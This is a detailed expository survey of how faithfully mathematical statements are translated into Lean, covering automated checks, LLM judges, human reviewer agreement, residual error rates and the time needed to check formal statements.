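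For Bastounis and colleagues, this is a mistranslation, because the textbook refers to a number that doesn't exist, and a faithful translator would have refused. To know when to refuse, the translator has to determine whether nₑ exists. They prove that no program can do this for every e, even with the help of an oracle for the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops on a given input. The proof has three steps:

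1. By a known theorem about polynomial equations, every program has a matching equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n.
2. For that equation, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Telling whether a program runs forever on at least one input is strictly harder than the halting problem.

Definitions of nₑ that alternate "for all" and "there is" more often lead to harder and harder problems, without limit. The phrase "any computational problem" refers to this.

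The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about translation assumes that a text with an undefined term has no faithful translation. A translator can instead write "there is a least n with this property, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity". A program can produce that sentence for every e without determining whether nₑ exists. If nₑ doesn't exist, the Lean statement is false, which seems a fair translation of a text that wrongly assumes that it does. The prover then has to determine whether the statement is true. Translators are often in this position, since they can state a conjecture faithfully without knowing whether it holds.

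The theorem also applies only to a translator that must be right in every one of infinitely many cases. A translator that may leave a text untranslated could avoid all such mistakes by requiring a proof that nₑ exists. The theorem limits people as much as machines, unless people can solve problems that no program can. Experts still write faithful statements every day, because ordinary papers usually define a number only when there is a reason to think it exists.

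Most ambiguity in mathematical prose is also of another kind. When an olympiad geometry problem places a point D "on BC", for example, the author knows what is meant and the translator has to guess. The theorem has no bearing on how often a model guesses wrong, which can only be measured. The 95% that Bai and colleagues found would be impossible if the difficulty affected typical statements.

The example does show a practical risk, because research papers are full of phrases such as "the least n such that" and "the limit of", and Lean often supplies a default value when the object does not exist. For instance, when the experts simplified a definition in Bai and colleagues' corpus, they replaced separately supplied velocities and accelerations with Lean's `deriv`, which returns 0 where a function has no derivative. The new definition is shorter and easier to read, but theorems that use it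 need a separate hypothesis that the derivatives exist.

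## Which mistranslations can software find before an expert looks?

A program can look for defects in a Lean statement without reading the source. Four such checks are common, and each finds a different kind of defect. The table shows each check applied to the faulty versions of Euclid's theorem given earlier.

| Check | What it finds | Faulty versions it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Find a counterexample or prove the negation | False statements | "For all" and "there is" swapped |
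| Derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Vacuous statements | The extra hypothesis n < 0 |
| Look for a suspiciously short proof | Statements that are too easy | Primality dropped; "implies" for "and"; `True` as the conclusion |
| Apply fixed rules to the text | Risky arithmetic, unused variables | `True` as the conclusion, since n is never used |

### False statements

If the source statement is true, software can show that a translation is wrong by refuting it. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built tries values from small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10. This is enough to refute Buzzard's first attempt at formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a counterexample using zeros. Other false translations need a proof to refute them. For the version of Euclid's theorem with swapped quantifiers, a prover has to show that no prime p exceeds every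 natural number, which it can do by noting that p does not exceed itself.

A strong prover can catch a large share of mistranslations by proving them false. In the geometry study by Shen and colleagues, the prover refuted 45 of at least 65 mistranslations.

Disproving a formal statement doesn't show whether the mistake came from the translation or the source. One problem in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For x = 0 and y = 1, the left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The source swapped x and u; the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The Lean version copies this error and adds another by omitting the definition of u.

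False statements also lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems that software had shown to be unprovable, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

### Contradictory and nearly contradictory hypotheses

To find vacuous statements, a program assumes all the hypotheses and tries to prove `False`. The checker in the same study uses tactics for simplification and linear arithmetic, so it can detect that x < 0 contradicts x > 0. Some contradictions require more mathematics. For example, a ProofNet exercise concerns two permutations σ and τ that move no common element and satisfy στ = e, where e leaves everything in place. The Lean version requires exactly one of the two to move each element. But στ = e makes τ the inverse of σ, so both move the same elements, and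 the hypotheses contradict each other unless there are no elements.

Hypotheses that don't contradict each other can still be so restrictive that the theorem is nearly useless. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a random quantity that changes at each step by an amount whose average, given everything known so far, is 0. An early Lean version also required each change to be known before it happened. A change that is already known equals its own average, so every change had to be 0 and the theorem covered only constant quantities. A program searching for a contradiction would find none, because a constant quantity satisfies all the hypotheses. The project's developers later repaired the condition.

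### Proofs that come too easily

A formal statement is worth rechecking if it should be hard to prove but has a short proof. The best-known case is Problem 124 on Erdős's list, which concerns sums of distinct powers of given whole numbers. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the company Harmonic, ran its system Aristotle on a Lean version of the problem, and it found a proof within hours. Buzzard replied to Nguyễn (2025) in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, asking for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited.

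The proof was easy because the statement followed from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a given sequence. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis from two of them.

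The translator was probably not to blame. Alexeev believed that the Lean version faithfully stated the problem as it appeared on the Erdős problems website, or something slightly stronger. The easy proof exposed a difference between what Erdős wrote and what he meant. Nobody could have found that difference by comparing the Lean text with the website.

The Lean version of Problem 480 mistranslates the problem by requiring m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle used this error to find a trivial proof.

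This check is much less useful for textbook exercises, many of which are supposed to be easy. Even the faithful version of Euclid's theorem has a very short Lean proof, because a prover can cite the theorem from Mathlib. The check also misses weakened statements that are still hard. For example, the 1983 olympiad inequality takes some thought to prove even if the translation omits the question about equality.

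### Rules for risky arithmetic

A program can also search for places where Lean's conventions for division, subtraction and square roots might matter. For each division a / b, the checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0, and warns if it can't. For a − b on natural numbers, it tries to prove that b ≤ a, and for a square root, that the number under the root is not negative. The proof attempts succeed in only about 60% of the cases where the statement does rule out the problem, so many warnings are false.

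The researchers ran all their checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. The table lists the main kinds.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division by something that might be 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might go below 0 | 796 |
| Square root, logarithm or similar, possibly outside its domain | 540 |
| Division that discards a remainder | 538 |
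| Axiom declared in the file | 199 |
| Counterexample | 79 |

Of the 4,833 findings, 398 are certified defects, meaning that a program established the problem, so nobody has to judge it. Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements, so the totals count some problems many times. The 199 axioms, all in ProverBench, make up half of the certified defects. An axiom lets a prover cite something that nobody has proved, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark but not a mistranslation.

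The number of warnings is a poor guide to quality, and the number of certified defects is more informative. Between an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F and a later revision, warnings and other findings rose from 79 to 135 while certified defects fell from 13 to 6. FormalMATH has 141 certified defects among its 5,560 problems, including 55 counterexamples, even after disproof attempts and expert review.

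A language model can remove some false warnings, but it also dismisses some genuine ones. GPT-5.2 reduced one set of ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277. On 55 warnings that the researchers had labelled by hand, it dismissed 7 of the 42 genuine ones.

Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a statement with a misspelt name may compile but be about an arbitrary object instead of the intended one. Lean rejects such statements when the `autoImplicit` option is off.

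### What these checks miss

The remaining faulty version of Euclid's theorem is Bertrand's postulate, which also requires the prime to be at most 2n. It is true, so no counterexample exists. Its only hypothesis is n > 0, which most numbers satisfy. Its proof is harder than Euclid's, and the statement contains no division or subtraction. None of the four checks would flag it, nor should they, because it is a valid theorem, though not the one in the source.

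To find mistakes like this, software has to read the source as well, which in practice means using a language model.

### Asking about one kind of error at a time

Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems from four benchmarks, many with known errors. For each problem, a model answered six separate yes-or-no questions, one for each kind of error, for a total of 552 answers. Each prompt defined the error and gave three examples.

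GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (recall), but only 24% of its alarms were correct (precision). These figures and its overall accuracy imply that the set contained about 84 errors, of which GPT-5.2 found about 77, and that it raised about 320 alarms, or three to four per problem. An expert who investigated every alarm would reject about three for each correct one, so reading all 92 problems from scratch might be quicker.

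False alarms would be an even bigger problem in a collection with fewer mistranslations. GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm on about 52% of the questions where the right answer was no. If its six answers about each statement were independent, about 99% of correct statements would get at least one false alarm. The answers are surely not independent, but an expert could still safely skip very few statements.

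Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.87, but cost $13.71 compared with $6.86 for GPT-5.2. Gemini Flash without extended reasoning cost $0.48 and reached a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.80, so the more expensive models improved the results only a little.

The next table gives the F1 score for each kind of error. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

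| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Missing, extra or wrong conditions | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifiers and indexing | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong type or domain | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Faulty source problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Wrongly translated premises or goals | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The low score in the last row may be partly due to the scoring, which counts an answer as a false alarm if the model detects a real mistake but puts it in the wrong category. The wrong category matters less to an expert, who will read the statement anyway.

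### Comparing statements piece by piece

A model that reads two statements as a whole can overlook a detail. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, describe a system for formalizing whole documents that forces a more detailed comparison:

1. Before seeing any Lean text, a model divides the source into objects, hypotheses and claims, with a quotation for each. A separate call to the model reviews the division.
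2. A program divides the Lean statement in the same way.
3. The model matches the pieces and describes how each pair differs.
4. A program grades each match from 3 (the same) to 0 (not supported). The lowest grade becomes the grade of the whole statement, which needs at least a 2 to pass.

If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only x > 0, the program finds no match for x < 1 and records an omission, without relying on the model to flag it.

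The method also caught an error in a miniF2F problem about an arithmetic series. The sum of a + kd over five values of k should be 70, but the Lean version writes `∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70`. Lean sums only a, then adds kd once, with a k unrelated to the sum. A judge that compared the statements directly, in a single call to the same model, accepted this translation.

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on 300 translations from miniF2F and ProofNet. Experts had labelled half of them inconsistent with the source. The researchers then rechecked every label against a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 made a first assessment without seeing the old labels or either method's verdicts, and the researchers confirmed each result. Of the 150 translations originally labelled consistent, 56 were relabelled inconsistent, and no label changed in the other direction.

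| Labels | Method | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct judge | 82.0% | 27 | 8 | 88.3% |
| Original | Piece by piece | 87.3% | 19 | 39 | 80.7% |
| Re-verified | Direct judge | 63.6% | 75 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Re-verified | Piece by piece | 77.7% | 46 | 10 | 81.3% |

The direct judge was more accurate than the detailed audit under the original labels but less accurate under the new ones. This change favours the detailed audit only if the new standard is sound. Under that standard, a translation is correct only if a reader can see at a glance that it matches the text. Of the 56 relabelled translations, 36 are equivalent to the source, but showing this takes an argument. Another 12 depend on a reading or assumption that the source does not state. For example, an exercise about operators comes from a textbook that assumes finite-dimensional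 spaces throughout. The Lean version includes this assumption and fails the new standard because the exercise itself doesn't mention it, though most mathematicians would accept the assumption because the textbook makes it.

Only 8 of the 56 are not at all equivalent to the source. If only those 8 labels had changed, the direct judge would have made at most 43 mistakes and the audit at least 50, so the direct judge would still have been more accurate.

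The audit caught more errors than the direct judge under both sets of labels, but the size of its lead with the original labels depends on how 10 cases are counted. The audit failed to produce a valid record in these cases, and Zhao and colleagues counted them as rejections. If they had counted them as acceptances, the audit would have caught 124 of the 150 errors, compared with 123 for the direct judge.

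The audit cost about 0.15 yuan (2 US cents) per statement, and a direct judgment cost 0.007 yuan. With the new labels, the audit caught 29 more errors than direct judgment in the 300 statements and cost about 43 yuan more, or 1.5 yuan per additional error. That is very little compared with the cost of an expert's time, so the audit's extra false alarms matter more than its price.

Even a detailed comparison can miss a mistake that comes from a difference in definitions. In an exercise by Herstein about the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices, an "ideal" must absorb multiplication from both sides. Lean's `Ideal` only has to absorb multiplication from the left, which makes the translated exercise false. The audit had retrieved Mathlib's definition, but the model was not required to compare it with the textbook's and accepted the translation.

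### Testing what a statement implies

*The Faithfulness Gap* uses a language model to write "probes", simpler statements that should or should not follow from the source. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover checks whether they follow from the translation being tested. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for an LLM judge. The method caught 94% of quantifier errors but only 66% of wrong types. Most of the test errors were made by altering correct statements according to fixed rules. On 384 translations written by a model, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, close to the experts' agreement with each other of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

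These results are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. One of the paper's own examples is the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum. The first line below is the faithful conclusion, and the second swaps the quantifiers:

```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The second line is trivial, since x can be y. A natural probe is that f is bounded above, which follows from the first line but should not follow from the second. The printed algorithm counts such a probe against a translation only if the prover refutes the claim that the translation implies it. The prover cannot do that here, because f is bounded, and an implication with a true conclusion is true. More generally, everything that follows from a true source is true, so probes that should follow from the source cannot expose a translation that is true but too weak. Probes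 that should not follow can still expose false translations, because a false statement implies other false ones, but a prover can often find those errors by disproving the translation directly.

Qiu and colleagues also present a case they consider undetectable, in which a translator replaces groups with monoids, where elements need not have inverses. The original statement says that a homomorphism between groups is injective if only the identity maps to the identity. The method judged the monoid version faithful, but that version is false. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the natural numbers under "take the larger", sending 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 maps to 0, but 1 and 2 both map to 1. The researchers list the test data as unavailable to the public, so outsiders cannot easily find out what the method detects in practice.

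### The best results so far

High scores for detecting mistranslations can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, that reached an F1 of 0.88. But about three quarters of their test translations were faulty, so a program that rejected everything would have scored about 0.86. The test errors were also artificial. On naturally occurring errors in miniF2F and ProofNet, FormalRx-8B scored 0.60. The best model they tested, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.74 and caught 68% of the faulty translations.

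The share of accepted translations that are faithful also depends on how often the translator is right. *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* (zhi0467) tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B as a judge. On ProofNet exercises, the judge accepted 13.7% of the unfaithful translations, and 76.0% of all the translations it accepted were faithful. On a small set of mostly graduate-level problems, it accepted 37.3% of the unfaithful translations, yet 80.9% of all those it accepted were faithful. The second share was higher because about 61% of the translations in that set were faithful to begin with, compared with 32% for ProofNet. Each verdict was the majority of 31 votes, but all 31 agreed 88% of the time on the ProofNet exercises, so more votes would hardly have helped.

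The most realistic test is LeanReviewBench, published in November 2026. It contains 197 translations from 18 real Lean projects, 110 of them labelled unfaithful, and includes the project definitions that each translation depends on. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate, at 82.7%. The wording of the prompt greatly affected how it worked. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol | Errors caught | False alarms | Statements an expert would have to read |
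|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 89 of 110 | 12 | 101 |
| Structured comparison | 101 of 109 | 39 | 140 |

The structured prompt catches 12 more errors and adds 39 statements to the expert's queue. For a library that other proofs will build on, that is probably worth the extra review. But these figures may overstate how well the model does. GPT-6 Astra, from the same company as the model, proposed the labels, and a person decided only the cases where it was uncertain, so a mistake that both models make would not show up.

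A correct rejection can also have a wrong explanation. One source requires a finite integral domain, a number system in which subtraction is always possible, but the Lean version does not require subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the translation but dismissed this difference, on the false grounds that any finite system satisfying the Lean conditions can be made into a field. The set {0, 1} with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication is a counterexample, because 1 + x is always 1, so 1 has no negative. The model based its rejection on the protocol's security condition instead, so an expert who trusted its explanation would have looked for the mistake in the wrong place. Of the 101 correct rejections made under the structured prompt, GPT-6 Astra judged that 92 gave reasons consistent with the reference explanation.

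## How reliably do experts write and check formal statements?

Most of the tests of software described so far treat an expert's verdict as correct, but experts also make mistakes when writing formal statements and often disagree when checking them.

### Errors in statements that people wrote

People who knew Lean wrote the formal statements in ProofNet and miniF2F, and three teams have since searched them for errors.

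| Benchmark | How the team looked for errors | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Reading, a prover, and searches for counterexamples and contradictions | 118 of 371 (31.8%) |
| ProofNet | Two readers and an adjudicator | about 143 of 371 (38.5%) |
| miniF2F | Two readers and an adjudicator | about 80 of 488 (16.4%) |
| miniF2F | Comparison with the problem text, and a proof of each corrected statement | up to 185 of 488 (38%) |

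Poiroux and colleagues found the 118 errors in ProofNet with the mix of reading and software described earlier. They give only the total, so we can't tell how many the readers would have found without the software.

Chen and colleagues labelled the statements in their collection, ConsistencyCheck, by reading alone. It has 859 items, the same number as the two benchmarks combined. Six senior doctoral students with Lean experience did the labelling. Two of them judged each statement independently and had to explain any discrepancy in writing, and a third, more senior annotator made the final decision.

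Reading a formal statement can reveal errors that a prover would miss. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that any root of x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11 is also a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients and degree at most 80. The formal version has 11 in place of √11 and requires a degree below 80. The annotators spotted both changes.

This version is true, so no prover could have refuted it. Its polynomial contains only three square roots, √2, √5 and √7, whose signs can be chosen in 2³ = 8 ways. Multiplying the eight resulting polynomials gives one with rational coefficients and degree 8 · 5 = 40. With √11 included, there are 16 ways and the degree is 80, which is where the textbook's bound comes from.

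The two ProofNet counts differ by about 25. Differences between Lean versions probably explain little of this gap. The entry that Chen and colleagues print is in Lean 3 syntax, but the Lean 4 texts that Poiroux and colleagues corrected are almost literal copies of the Lean 3 originals. Strictness is a likelier explanation, since the annotators had to mark a statement wrong for any discrepancy in meaning. Even a small change of standard can have a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues tightened theirs, 56 of 150 translations previously judged right were judged wrong. Some of the 25 may also be real errors that the first team missed.

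The larger count for miniF2F includes statements that are easier than the original problems. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements, 88 simplified ones and 81 excessively simplified ones, for a total of 185 if no statement is in two groups. They counted a statement as simplified if, for example, it left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only nonnegative real numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

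Many of the milder simplifications made little difference to a strong prover. Goedel-V2 proved 75 of the 88 simplified statements before the corrections and 68 afterwards. Of the 81 excessively simplified statements, it proved 73 before and 55 afterwards. It also proved 9 of the 16 unprovable statements once they were corrected.

The unprovable statements had stayed in use for years. The Kimina team had repaired only five such theorems before Ospanov and colleagues reported 16. To rule out further unprovable statements, Ospanov and colleagues supplied a formal proof of every corrected statement. These proofs guarantee that each statement is true, but a true statement can still mistranslate the original problem.

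The lower figure of 16.4% may leave out some errors. Chen and colleagues used their annotators' labels to test seven language models as judges, and the best model agreed with the annotators on 85.8% of items. For five of the seven models, the published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that the annotators marked about 325 of the 859 items wrong, but the published error shares for miniF2F and ProofNet imply a total of only about 223. If the total of 325 and the ProofNet share are both right, the annotators rejected about 182 miniF2F statements, or 37%, which is very close to the count by Ospanov and colleagues.

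One possible explanation is that the 16.4% excludes miniF2F statements that the annotators marked wrong for containing an answer that the problem text did not give. They accepted a statement that contained the answer if the text gave it too. For example, they approved the Lean version of a 1991 AIME problem whose text ends with "Show that it is 743".

### How often reviewers agree

The best direct evidence on reviewers comes from Zhang and colleagues. Three people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the same translations from 0 to 10 without seeing the LLM judges' grades. A score of at least 9 counted as faithful.

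Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of the random sample of Aristotle's translations. They agreed less often, on 69.6% to 74.6%, when reviewing 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected.

Even these lower figures look better than they are, because two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each reviewer accepted statements at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

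The next table gives the acceptance rates on the random sample and on the 67 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent that compiled but that at least one of the two judges had not accepted.

| Reviewer | Accepted in the random sample | Accepted among the agent's rejected translations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 36 of 58 (62%) | 22 of 67 (33%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 51 of 59 (86%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 46 of 56 (82%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |

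Reviewers 3 and 4 accepted 27% and 13% of the agent's rejected translations. If they had decided independently, they would both accept about 4% (0.27 × 0.13) and both reject about 64% (0.73 × 0.87). With unrounded rates, the total agreement expected by chance is 67%. If they agreed on 74% of the translations, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be (0.74 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.2.

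For the 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.12 to 0.27, so agreement was only a little better than chance. The same formula gives roughly 0.4 to 0.65 for the random sample. Raw agreement can also greatly overstate how consistent LLM judges are when most items belong to one class, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

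The gap between the two sets is partly due to selection. A random sample contains many translations that are clearly right, while the rejected ones include most of the borderline cases. The random sample also includes six translations that did not compile. These counted as unfaithful whatever score a reviewer gave, which probably raised agreement.

Reviewer 2 accepted the smallest share of the random sample but the largest share of the agent's rejected translations, so the reviewers differed in more than strictness. Because they disagreed, a score depends on how researchers combine the verdicts. A majority of reviewers approved 44 of the 46 translations by Aristotle that had passed both LLM judges. All three reviewers scored 44 of the 46, but they unanimously approved only 32 of those.

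### Disagreements and shared mistakes

Some disagreements are about what counts as faithful. One exercise asks for a proof that the map from a group G to G × H that sends x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. Aristotle's translation was:

```
theorem products (G H : Type*) [Group G] [Group H] :
    Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H) := by sorry
```

Mathlib calls this map `MonoidHom.inl G H`, and its type already specifies that it is a homomorphism, so the theorem only needs to include injectivity. Both LLM judges gave the translation 10 points, while the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. The reviewers understood the Lean text but disagreed about whether a property given by a type counts as part of the statement.

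In other cases, a reviewer overlooked a fact. The agent's theorem about matrix groups, described earlier, is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0. The reviewers gave it scores of 10, 5 and 2. The one who gave it 10 evidently did not think of this convention, and nothing in the statement would have reminded them of it.

The majority also missed at least three errors, which were later confirmed in Lean. Two are the errors described earlier, in Aristotle's statement about `HasSum` and in the translation that dropped the condition a ≤ b. The third is in a translation that required a group to be isomorphic to the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, where the translator presumably meant addition. Under multiplication, 0 has no inverse, so these integers do not form a group and no group can be isomorphic to them.

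Labels can be unreliable even when every translation is checked twice. Poiroux and colleagues judged each translation of a ProofNet exercise twice, but Li and colleagues later changed 102 of the 471 labels they reviewed.

For translations like these, a model can be about as useful as another human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues compared a two-model review with three human reviewers. When two of the reviewers agreed, the third reached the same verdict 77% to 84% of the time, depending on which reviewer was the third, and the models did so 84% to 91% of the time. The two who agreed may both have been wrong, so these figures do not prove that the models were more accurate.

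### Is the check easy or hard?

Buzzard writes in the Xena post that a Lean expert will "typically (but not always)" find it easy to tell whether a formal statement matches a paper's theorem. He argues that any mathematician competent in Lean could see what is wrong with the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. His exceptions are statements, such as the Hodge conjecture, that rest on thousands of lines of definitions outside Mathlib.

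By contrast, Lee and colleagues found verification the most time-consuming and subtle part of their work on the exercises in Dummit and Foote, although the team consisted of advanced graduate students and mathematicians with doctorates. One person prepared each exercise and another reviewed it. They point out that if a statement isn't proved, a mistake in its meaning can go unnoticed.

One of the errors they describe was in a statement that a person had written by hand. The exercise is to prove that the inverse of a product a₁a₂⋯aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The first version was:

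```
theorem DF_1_1_15 {G : Type*} [Group G] (l : List G) :
    (l.foldl (· * ·) 1)⁻¹ = (l.map (·⁻¹)).foldr (· * ·) 1 := by sorry
```

The left side multiplies the elements of the list `l` and inverts the result. The right side inverts each element with `map`, then multiplies the inverses with `foldr`, starting from the right-hand end. The author may have expected `foldr` to reverse the order of the factors, but it changes only the position of the brackets. For a two-element list, the theorem becomes (ab)⁻¹ = a⁻¹b⁻¹, which is false unless a and b commute.

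Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake and suggested reversing the list first. A search for counterexamples in a small noncommutative group would also have exposed it. Lee and colleagues recommend using such models for a second reading, but both people still have to approve every statement.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile because they describe different tasks. Buzzard describes comparing one finished Lean statement with a paper's main theorem. Lee and colleagues had to release 430 exact statements. For each exercise, they first rewrote the text so that it made sense without the rest of the book. They also had to decide how to treat exercises that ask for an answer, and sometimes had to write definitions that Mathlib lacks.

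One exercise, for example, asks for a proof that the Galois group of x⁵ + 15x + 12 is F₂₀, a group with 20 elements. Mathlib does not define F₂₀, so the team defined it by two generators u and v with u⁴ = v⁵ = 1 and uvu⁻¹ = v². If someone had typed v instead of v², the statement would still have compiled, but the theorem would have been about a commutative group instead of F₂₀. According to both accounts, then, missing definitions make the check harder.

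The number of statements also matters, because a reader who is right 98% of the time would probably call the work easy but still misjudge about nine statements out of 430. The reviewer who gave the matrix theorem 10 points may also have found that check easy.

Experience with Lean could also explain part of the difference. Buzzard means Lean experts, and graduate training in mathematics or computer science doesn't make someone a Lean expert. The agreement rates that Zhang and colleagues report may therefore understate what Lean experts could do. But Buzzard bases his view on experience and gives no error rate for these experts.

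### How many errors are left after review

What a user needs to know is how many of the statements that a reviewer has approved are still wrong. This depends on the reviewer and on the quality of the translations before review. Suppose that a share e of the translations is unfaithful. The reviewer catches a share r of these, and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The reviewer then approves two groups:

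- unfaithful translations that the reviewer missed, which make up e(1 − r) of the total;
- faithful translations, which make up (1 − e)(1 − f).

The share of approved statements that are wrong is the first group divided by both together:

e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The next table shows this calculation for two starting error rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the agent's compiling translations are unfaithful. Among translations that also passed both LLM judges, human reviewers rejected 5 of 116, or 4.3%. The values r = 80% and f = 0 are illustrative assumptions, since no study has measured them for these translations.

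| Per 1,000 translations | e = 30% | e = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful before review | 300 | 43 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 240 | 34 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 60 | 9 |
| Faithful and approved | 700 | 957 |
| Wrong among approved | 7.9% | 0.9% |

With the same reviewer, about one approved statement in 13 is wrong in the first case and one in 112 in the second. The second rate is probably an underestimate, because errors that two LLM judges missed are likely to be harder for people to see too. If the reviewer catches only half of them, 2.2% of the approved statements are wrong.

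Wrongly rejecting faithful translations has a smaller effect. With e = 30% and f = 10%, the share of wrong statements rises from 7.9% to 8.7%. The bigger problem is that somebody has to re-examine 70 faithful translations.

A second reviewer who also caught 80% of the errors, independently of the first, would leave only 12 of the original 300, or 1.7% of the approved statements. But reviewers with similar knowledge tend to overlook the same errors. If the second reviewer caught only half of the 60 errors that the first had missed, 4.1% of the approved statements would be wrong.

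In the geometry study by Shen and colleagues, the prover refuted 22 of the 157 statements that the experts had approved, so at least 14% of the approved statements were wrong. Even if every rejection was right, the experts caught at most 66% of the errors. The prover could expose only false statements, so any approved statement that was true but unfaithful would raise the share of approved statements that were wrong and lower the share of errors caught.

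## Is checking a formal statement faster than checking an informal proof?

Checking the formal statement is probably faster when the proof is long and Mathlib already has the definitions, but probably slower when the proof is short or the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. No published experiment appears to have timed experts doing both tasks on the same results, so this answer relies on separate measurements and rough arithmetic.

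The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a contest in July and August 2026 with ten research-level problems in number theory. Entrants sent in 228 submissions, most or all written with AI, containing 4,802 pages of informal proofs and over a million lines of code, some of it in Lean. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians who knew the problems read the informal proofs with the help of AI-written summaries that listed possible gaps. A Lean expert judged the Lean code without summaries, because that task was "easier and less time-consuming". The expert had to check that the code compiled, that it assumed nothing unproved, and that the definitions and theorem matched the problem.

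Sorani and colleagues don't report how many hours the checking took. The contest also suited Lean, because its problems are explicit formulas for constants such as π and e, which have short statements. Different people did the two kinds of checking, so the comparison is between two kinds of expert as well as two tasks.

A reader can also reject a formal solution that doesn't state the theorem without looking at its proof, but may have to read most of an informal proof before finding the mistake. Of the four Lean solutions to one of the contest's open conjectures, one was complete and correct, one proved only part of the result, and two did not state the theorem. Several of the informal proofs of the same conjecture received a verdict of only "likely correct".

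### Minutes per formal statement

In *INDIMATHBENCH*, Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues (2025) timed a Lean expert producing formal statements of 36 Indian olympiad problems, 12 under each of three conditions. The expert could use any AI assistant in all three conditions, but the prepared material differed between them.

| Prepared material | Time for 12 problems | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 52 min | 14 min |
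| Translations by several models | 1 h 47 min | 9 min |
| The same, ranked, with notes on their mistakes | 49 min | 4 min |

A second annotator checked all 36 statements and found them correct. The 4 minutes include choosing, editing and checking a translation, so checking alone may take less time. But only one person took part, and the problems differed between conditions. The notes also usually described the mistakes in the top-ranked translation, so a reviewer without such notes would probably need longer.

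Four minutes is not much time to notice a subtle mistake. One problem asks for a proof that if a function f on the positive integers satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n), and m + n always divides f(m) + f(n), then f(n) = nᵏ for some odd k. Several models used Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and this makes the theorem false. The function that is 0 everywhere satisfies both conditions but is not a power of n, since f(1) would have to be 1. Biyani and colleagues instead blame the case m = n = 0, which they call undefined, but in Lean that case only forces f(0) to be 0.

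For FormalMATH, Yu and colleagues report a cost of $6.89 per statement, with 12 annotators working over 22 days. They do not report the hours worked. The annotators kept 72.09% of the statements and ended with 5,560, so they must have read about 7,700, or 29 per person per day. If they worked eight hours every day, each statement took about 16 minutes, or less if their days were shorter.

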